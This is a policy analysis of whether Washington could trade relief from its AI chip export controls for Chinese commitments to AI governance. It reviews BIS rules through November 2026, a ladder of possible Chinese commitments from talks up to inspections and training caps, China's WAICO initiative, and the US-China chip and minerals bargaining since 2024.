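# Trading US chip export controls for Chinese participation in AI governance

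## The export controls and the proposed trade

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Over the same period, several researchers have proposed an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under the proposed trade, Washington would relax some of its chip controls, or make other linked concessions, and in return China would accept such an agency, with the power to limit AI development and check that states and companies comply.

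Chips are central to both sides of the proposed trade because they share key properties with uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, quantifiable because engineers can count operations, and excludable because a government can withhold the chips. The first two properties make it possible for an agency to inspect compute, and the third lets Washington offer access to chips in the trade. The proposals Ansari reviews include Belfield's for an International AI Agency alongside a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

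### What the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers. BIS can loosen a control by taking an item off the list, exempting a buyer, or changing how officials judge licence applications. For example, it can replace a "presumption of denial", under which officials start from refusal, with "case-by-case review", under which they are open to approval. Changing how applications are judged attracts the least notice of the three, but it can matter as much as the others.

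Finished AI chips are the best-known item. BIS ranks them by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each operation. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's H100 and H200 at 15,832 each, which corresponds to 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Under the first rules, BIS also considered how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China. In October 2023, BIS replaced link speed with performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

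The second item is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. A Chinese firm that can design and manufacture a good processor still needs HBM to turn it into a good AI chip, and Chinese supply is short. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on HBM in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

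The controls also cover chipmaking machines and chip design software. They reach some equipment from outside the United States, including the Dutch company ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest circuit patterns. They do this partly through "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreigners make with US technology. The December 2024 rule created more foreign direct product rules and clarified the treatment of software keys, the codes that unlock a program for use. It also added or revised sixteen entries on the control list for memory, machines and related software, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

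Remote access, the newest item, differs from the others because no hardware crosses a border. A Chinese company rents time on chips in someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for instance, and sends its work there over the internet. BIS introduced a specific control on this only in November 2026.

### How the rules developed

The controls have mostly tightened since 2022, with reversals. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the most ambitious of them, the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as requiring a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for close allies and caps for many other countries. The rule also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025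 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

| Date | Step | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment |
| 17 October 2023 | First tightening | BIS adopts performance density, covers more machines and extends chip licensing to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq |
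| 2 December 2024 | Memory and machines | BIS adds HBM and more equipment, and puts 140 organisations on the Entity List, which bars them from controlled goods without a licence |
| January to May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | BIS issues a worldwide licensing system, then declines to enforce it |
| April to July 2025 | H20 ban and reversal | Washington stops sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to fit the rules for China, then agrees to license them again |
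| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | BIS moves H200-class chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote access rule | BIS restricts rented compute, adds five countries and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule |

The January 2026 rule is the nearest existing model for the relaxation a trade would need. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are within those limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, is not. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US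 customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year.

These conditions all apply to the exporter, the laboratory or the buyer, and not to the Chinese government, so the rule relaxed a major control without attaching any term about AI governance. Oddly, a Shenzhen company's application for H200s may be judged case by case, while its Singapore subsidiary's application for the same chips still faces a presumption of denial. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

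BIS issued the January change as a final rule with immediate effect, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from advance notice and public comment. A US administration can therefore grant or withdraw such a concession within days.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Before this rule, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but it appeared that they could lawfully rent them. BIS had earlier advised that the regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and the National Law Review attributes much of that rise to data centres that served Chinese customers.

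The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, attaches a licence requirement to the hardware instead. (Following an executive order, the text writes "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules had "AI".) A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies, or companies from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. With the H100 rounded to 16,000 TPP, the sum is simple:

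12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At the H100's exact rating of 15,832 TPP, the 758th chip crosses the threshold. That many chips would fill about 95 standard eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each, the fifth rack crosses it. The threshold is much lower than the AI Diffusion Rule's, which would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

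The threshold applies to the compute that Chinese firms can use, not to the data centre's total capacity. A data centre with 20,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese firms stays below it. BIS adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share work or resources, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a larger contract over several sites. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold two years after it bought its chips, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Suppliers must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

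The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It also does not cover chips inside the United States, so the National Law Review reads it as not applying to a Chinese company that rents chips in a Texas data centre. Officials will review applications case by case, so BIS can be strict or lenient without changing the text.

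The restriction on remote access has a less settled legal basis than the older controls. BIS maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this position with the Bureau's earlier advice and with its support for a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. Beijing would concede less in a negotiation for relief from a restriction that it expected a US court to strike down.

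The rule also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which such shipments require a licence, up from about 40. The rule also gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip of Chinese design falls outside the controls. The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had gone unenforced for eighteen months, changed little in practice, though it removed that rule's control on model weights from the regulations.

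The rules on direct sales to China have not changed since January. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a presumption of denial applies, except for a limited case-by-case path for weaker chips. So in December 2026 a Chinese company can apply to buy H200s for use at home, has little prospect of buying anything stronger, and can rent large amounts of the stronger chips abroad only if BIS licenses the arrangement.

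### The vocabulary of the bargain

*Issue linkage* means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. For example, a government might lower its steel tariff only if its neighbour opens a fishing ground, even though the two issues are otherwise unrelated. The proposed trade would link US chip export controls to Chinese participation in AI governance.

A *side payment* is a benefit that one party gives another to get it to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. For example, the owner of a ground-floor flat gains nothing from a lift, but may vote for one if the neighbours upstairs pay to repaint the entrance hall. In the proposed trade, access to US chips would be the side payment for China's participation in the agency.

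A *bargaining chip* is something a party holds or builds in order to give it up in a negotiation. Washington has already used an export control this way, whatever its original purpose. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Less than two months later, after trade talks with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

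*Leverage* is the ability to make the other side worse off if it refuses, whether or not the two sides exchange anything. The only ferry company serving an island has leverage over the islanders because it could cancel sailings, even in years when it never does.

Chip controls give China a reason to join the agency only if Washington would ease them in return. Suppose, for illustration, that the controls set China back 10 units a year and that membership would set it back 4. If Washington will never lift the controls, China loses 10 by refusing and 14 by joining, so it refuses. If Washington lifts them all on the day China joins, China loses 4 instead of 10, so it joins. But China could then leave the next day and lose nothing, unless Washington can bring the controls back.

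Trading away only part of the controls reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If Washington lifts half, China loses 5 from the remaining controls and 4 from the agency, a total of 9, compared with 10 if it refuses. China joins by a thin margin, and Washington keeps some leverage for the next dispute. But the margin depends on what China expects to happen if it refuses. If it sees an even chance that Washington will drop the controls anyway, for commercial reasons or in a trade deal about something else, it loses only 5 on average by refusing, and the offer to lift half fails. The H20 reversal and the H200 rule give Beijing some reason to hope for this, though the remote access rule gives it reason for doubt.

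The threat of restoring a control also has limits. The United States can stop issuing new licences and cut off rented access to chips, but chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working.

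## Deciding what China would be asked to accept

Chinese participation in AI governance could mean anything from a yearly meeting of diplomats to foreign inspectors counting chips in Chinese data centres. Washington has to decide which form it wants before it can judge what to offer. The possible requests can be ranked roughly by how much China would have to give up, though caps on training only partly fit this order.

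| Rung | What China would do | What it would reveal or give up | How others could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Send officials and technical experts to scheduled meetings | How well its government understands AI risks | China cancels meetings, or sends people who cannot discuss the subject |
| Incident channel | Report serious AI accidents and attacks, and answer questions about them | That a Chinese system failed, and perhaps how | A foreign victim or intelligence agency learns of an incident that China kept quiet |
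| Shared prohibition | Forgo one use of AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch | A possible military advantage | Seldom, short of espionage, because the forbidden thing is software |
| Common testing standards | Test powerful models for agreed dangers by agreed methods | Test results, and some of what its testers know about weapons | Outsiders rerun the tests on a released model and get different results |
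| Reporting of compute | Declare large clusters of AI chips and large training runs | The number, type and location of its chips | Satellite images, electricity use or chip sales do not match the declarations |
| Inspection | Admit an AI agency's staff to data centres | Physical access to strategic sites, and possibly to models | Inspectors find undeclared or altered chips, or officials turn them away |
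| Caps on training | Keep every training run below an agreed size | Any system that would need a larger run | Inspectors find more chip use than the declared runs explain |

### Talks, incident reports and prohibitions

The two governments already have the least demanding commitments in some form. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create an incident channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They did not define which incidents the channel covers or what each side must tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Until they do, neither side can really break the agreement. A stricter version might require each government to report within 24 hours when an AI system developed on its territory breaks into a foreign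 network. Others could partly check compliance, since the victim would often know of the break-in.

Talks can be useful even without binding terms. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the risks from its own systems for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and the two meet to compare methods and learn what the other is doing. The Americans cannot rely on Chinese officials' assurances that they take a risk seriously, but detailed questions will often show whether anyone in Beijing has worked on the problem. Without such contact, Sheehan argues, each side will assume that the other has dropped all caution to win.

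What China would be asked to accept depends on who attends the talks. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recalls that in 2024 the US sent technical experts to the only US-China AI dialogue under President Biden, while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council at the time, concludes that China sees safety talks as a way to get technology. One meeting is weak evidence for that, but it shows that China can attend every session without contributing anything.

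A shared prohibition may be harder to check than talks, even though it sounds more demanding. China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans would always decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement included it, so outsiders don't know which actions count as major. Even with a precise text, a foreign observer could not see whether an officer or a program chose a target. McGuire doubts that either side would accept such a limit on any military capability other than nuclear weapons.

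### Common tests

Testing standards would commit China to routine work that it already does in part. Chinese regulators require companies to register and test many models before release. Sheehan describes their system as the most extensive in the world, but it began as a way to control information online. A safety agreement would add tests for abilities such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

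Joint safety research would carry some risk for Washington too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it can go wrong. Some safety methods also make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The work may help the weaker side more than the stronger. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers can expose what a government knows about those weapons, and a partner could hide a backdoor in software that the two sides build together. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and shared protocols to be among the safer subjects for rivals to research together.

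Each country also exposes much less if it runs its own tests by an agreed method than if the two test one model together. As a rough test for what to share, Sheehan suggests that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because it was safer if Soviet weapons had locks.

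Outsiders can repeat the tests when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. For a private model, they would need access to the system and perhaps to the weights, so China would be asked to accept something close to inspection.

### Declaring chips and admitting inspectors

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the proposal that most resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country would first regulate its own developers. Companies would notify their government before a large training run, and might later need its approval. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. They could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors would then visit to check whether the machines matched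 the reports. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems, monitor compliance and share some of the benefits of AI. Only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips.

Belfield's plan combines two designs that would place different demands on China. Under certification, Chinese regulators would inspect Chinese data centres, and the agency would examine the regulators' rules and records. Beijing would keep foreigners away from its machines, but other governments would have to trust officials who answer to the same leadership as the developers. Under an international inspectorate, the agency's own staff would inspect the data centres. Certification is therefore more intrusive than reporting but less intrusive than international inspection, and it could be a step towards it. Belfield puts trial inspections in the last of five phases, after joint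 tests and agreed safeguards, and thinks building the institutions may take decades.

The size at which reporting starts determines how much China would have to disclose. Belfield uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which by 2024 had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, an assumption for illustration, it needs:

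10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer would need about 32,500 H100s to finish the run in 90 days. With 750 chips, the threshold for the US remote access rule, it would take more than ten years. An agency concerned only with runs of this size could ignore most Chinese data centres, which would make reporting less burdensome for Beijing and easier to check.

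McGuire asserts that any agreement to limit Chinese AI would be impossible to verify. This is nearly true of a promise about military software, but less convincing for large clusters, which are hard to hide and use chips from very few suppliers. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export lists. An agency could compare the suppliers' sales with China's declarations. Smuggling already weakens this check, and growth in China's own chip production would weaken it further, though McGuire expects that production to reach only about 2 percent of US firms' AI computing power this year. Belfield also accepts that his scheme would be much less effective if developers could spread a large run over many small sites, or needed far less compute for the same result.

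No one has yet shown that such checks work between rivals. Washington could ask China to help develop them before asking it to accept inspections. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists tested nuclear verification methods together, and Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping later arms control agreements.

An honest declaration would help Washington close the routes used to smuggle chips into China, a drawback for Beijing that the nuclear comparison tends to obscure. McGuire lists smuggled chips among the sources of Chinese computing power, and a full register would show the Bureau of Industry and Security how many had arrived and where they were. China would have good reason to under-report unless Washington promised not to use the register to enforce its export controls.

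### Who would lose from a cap

A treaty capping training would set a maximum size for any training run and enforce it through declarations and inspections. A Democratic member of Congress quoted by VOA has made similar demands, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

How hard a cap would be for China to accept depends largely on its level. If both countries agreed to train nothing larger than the largest American system of the day, American developers would have to stop scaling up at once, while Chinese developers could continue until their systems reached the same size. McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind. At that pace, a common cap would remove most of the American lead in training within a year, and China would give up nothing until then. The United States would still have far more chips for running its systems.

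Unlike an equal cap, one modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would fix China in second place. That treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to have them. A similar cap on AI would let countries that already had the largest systems keep them and stop others from building equally large ones. Beijing might therefore object less to an equal cap than to the inspectors who would enforce it, while Washington might object more to the cap.

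### What China has proposed

China has its own proposals for AI governance, and they are among the less demanding options. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control of AI and for testing based on risk. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which plainly include the US chip controls. The Action Plan that China published in July 2025 added proposals on computing infrastructure, open-source software, common standards and sharing information about threats. Neither document would give an international body the right to enter a data centre or stop a training run.

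In the same month, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. Others joined later, including Vietnam and Iran on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) reports that no Western state had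 joined and that the nine-page treaty gives companies and civil society no role.

On 6 November, China's legislature approved the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first country to ratify it, and the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry was then still working to bring the organisation into operation. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but Klerk.ru gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

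WAICO's main functions are to align technical standards, make AI products work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Such standards help products from different countries connect, but they don't test models for dangerous abilities. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, according to Kazakhstan's notice on the draft agreement, cited in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. None of these accounts mentions compulsory reports on compute, inspections or limits on training. A contributor to the international law site Völkerrechtsblog proposed a stronger WAICO, inspired by the IAEA, with authority to monitor compliance.

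The Chinese design is more ambitious on access to technology. WAICO's stated aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, and the Foreign Ministry wants it to focus on building capacity in developing countries. The research institute CEIAS expects WAICO to serve China more by giving it additional partners and a standing group of supporters at the United Nations than by shaping rules. That seems a fair reading, since most of WAICO's members lack advanced AI and want it.

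This complicates the proposed trade, because Washington would offer chips in exchange for commitments on governance, while Beijing treats access to technology as part of governance. Chinese negotiators could describe relief from the controls as the correction of an unfair barrier and accept it without offering anything in return. They could also say that China founded and belongs to an international AI organisation, and ask why the United States does not join. Washington therefore has to request specific powers, such as the right to visit a declared cluster, because a request for "participation" alone would cover what China already does.

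### China's record on arms control

McGuire's doubts extend to arms control in general. He reports that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China has never had a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months. He thinks Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control and therefore resist it.

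China has nevertheless joined several arms control treaties. It acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but this is weak evidence that it will accept limits on its own weapons, since the treaty recognises China as a nuclear power and puts no ceiling on its arsenal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, is better evidence. It bans a whole class of weapons for every member, and China has had to declare former production sites and admit international inspectors. China also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after carrying out 45 tests to the United States' more than a thousand. But it had finished its last series of tests two months earlier, and neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

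These cases suggest that Beijing resists limits that would hold it below the United States, rather than arms control as such. It can accept treaties that bind everyone or give it a privileged place, and it joined these without needing a missile crisis first. The test ban fits this pattern less well, because China accepted a lasting disadvantage in test experience. McGuire also calls China's compliance poor, and its record on missile and nuclear export pledges partly supports that charge. Still, China would be more likely to accept an agency with equal duties for all members than a bilateral limit on Chinese AI, even if both required the same inspections.

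### The obligations of the United States

Equal duties would also mean inspectors in Virginia and Texas. American companies would have to declare their clusters and training runs, and they have more of both than Chinese companies do. President Trump has rejected the idea in general terms. VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit with Xi, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

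He has also said that AI has "some bad elements" and needs care, and his government did agree to the dialogue and the incident channel. Current American policy is therefore compatible with the lower rungs, but not with an agency that has powers of inspection. China would have little reason to make a major concession to an agency that Washington itself refuses to admit, so an administration that wanted to trade chip access for inspections would first have to change its own position.

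### Matching the price to the rung

How far Washington relaxes its chip controls should depend on how much China commits to. Washington should offer no relief in exchange for regular talks, because they would demand almost nothing of China and, as McGuire notes, the Chinese government has long wanted them. The same applies to China's membership of WAICO. An incident channel with real reporting duties might justify a small concession, while declarations of compute and visits by inspectors could justify a large one.

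Sheehan would keep chips out of safety talks. If China's only interest is looser controls, he writes, the United States should walk away, because real progress on safety requires sustained effort that a government will not make as a half-hearted favour to someone else. This argument is persuasive for talks and joint research, where outsiders cannot measure how hard the Chinese side is trying, but less so for inspections. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre whether or not the host government cares about safety, and can report being refused entry. If Washington licensed more H200s in return for another round of meetings, it would have less left to offer in exchange for inspectors' access.

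## What the two governments have traded and refused to trade since 2024

Washington has relaxed chip controls several times since 2024 in return for minerals or money, but it is not known to have done so in return for a Chinese commitment on AI governance. China came closest to seeking such a deal in Geneva in May 2024, but the United States had already ruled it out. Beijing has since made a few modest commitments on AI without receiving any relaxation of chip controls in return.

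| Date | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Refused to negotiate over its chip controls | Tied progress on AI safety to relief from them, according to former US officials |
| November 2024, Lima | Affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed the same |
| June and July 2025 | Lifted new curbs on chip design software and on the H20 | Sped up export licences for rare earths |
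| October 2025, Busan | Suspended the Affiliates Rule and cut tariffs | Suspended new controls on rare earths and an older ban on other minerals |
| December 2025 | Approved H200 sales for a 25 percent share of the revenue | Limited its companies' purchases |
| September 2026, Washington | Kept export controls off the agenda and agreed to an AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed to both without mentioning chips in its announcement |
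| November 2026, Shenzhen | Restricted remote access to chips, then reached an oral understanding on military AI | Joined the understanding, threatened countermeasures and extended its minerals suspension |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold AI talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Before the first session, US officials said their "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024).

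When American and Chinese delegates met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Former Biden officials go further in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), saying that Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the controls.

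Beijing's account supports only part of this. Its Foreign Ministry said that China had "expressed a stern stance" on US restrictions, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, but that is a protest, not an offer. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024. But no public account specifies what China would have done about AI safety if the Americans had agreed. The Chinese delegates may have had a package in mind, or they may have just wanted the controls lifted before discussing anything else.

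According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation included not only diplomats but also the ministries for science and for industry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator, which would have to carry out a safety commitment. This complicates the common American explanation that the talks failed because of who attended. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), like McGuire, describes a mismatch between experts and diplomats. The Chinese agencies may still have sent people with little technical knowledge.

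An article in The Diplomat that month suggested that credible Chinese safety commitments would address many of Washington's stated reasons for the controls, and could therefore reopen the supply of advanced chips. China would devote substantial resources to testing its models and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. That work would not necessarily speed up development of its most capable systems. The article also reported that on the day of the Geneva talks, Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese goods and quadrupled the duty on electric vehicles to more than 100 percent. This gave good reason to doubt that safety commitments would be enough, because some American restrictions plainly served economic aims that such commitments could not satisfy.

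Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi both affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already pledged this in public, while China, as The Diplomat noted in May, had stayed silent. Only China's commitment was therefore new, and Washington gave nothing in return. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement and exchanged no concessions. If they are right, Lima is evidence that Beijing will say publicly what it already intends to do, but poor evidence that it will accept a limit it dislikes.

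About two weeks after the Lima meeting, the United States added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but told the Los Angeles Times that it did not seem particularly interested.

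### Minerals against chips in 2025

The December 2024 ban began a different kind of bargaining, in which each side restricted something the other needed. China is well placed for this because it produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited by The Straits Times. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and foreign carmakers ran short within weeks.

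Washington answered in late May by requiring the main suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to get licences to sell to China. Negotiators met in London in June. China agreed to speed up its rare earth licences, and by early July the United States had withdrawn the software curbs. This is the clearest exchange in the record. Each side gave up one identifiable restriction and could tell within weeks whether the other had kept its word, for instance by whether rare earth magnets arrived.

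The H20 reversal in July is harder to classify. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration had put the H20 into the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pressed for the reversal for months and had met Trump days before it. Officials who had just given a company what it wanted had some reason to say they had done so in exchange for something from China. In August, Nvidia and AMD also agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China, so the concession brought in money too.

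Beijing did not treat access to the H20 as a gain. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted easier access to high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. The US government did not grant it. China's two positions are consistent, because H20s would compete with Huawei's processors, while imported memory would help Huawei make more of them. Nobody has suggested that China offered safety commitments in return for the memory.

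The largest exchange came in autumn 2025. On 29 September the United States issued the Affiliates Rule. On 9 October China announced new rare earth controls that also covered foreign products containing traces of Chinese material, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. China also suspended its earlier export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

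The Busan truce covered tariffs, port fees and much else, so no one can tell what the Affiliates Rule alone was worth. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war. That account fits the sequence of events, and it suggests that the United States does not hold all the leverage in a negotiation over chips.

### The H200 sale and Beijing's response

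On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that American companies could sell stronger chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The main product was Nvidia's H200. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) rates it as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. Trump said he had discussed the arrangement with Xi.

The Chinese government gave nothing in return that either side has made public. American companies would pay the American government, and Chinese customers might bear some of the cost through higher prices. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, calls the decision a concession that sets a damaging precedent for future negotiations. Someone who wanted to trade the controls for an AI agency would have much the same complaint, since Washington had accepted a commission for part of what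 it could have offered.

According to The Korea Times, Beijing resisted efforts by both Trump and Huang to bring the H200 into the Chinese market earlier in 2026, and later let a small number of technology companies buy limited quantities. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200 stock in the first half of the year. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not selling as late as 19 September. In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

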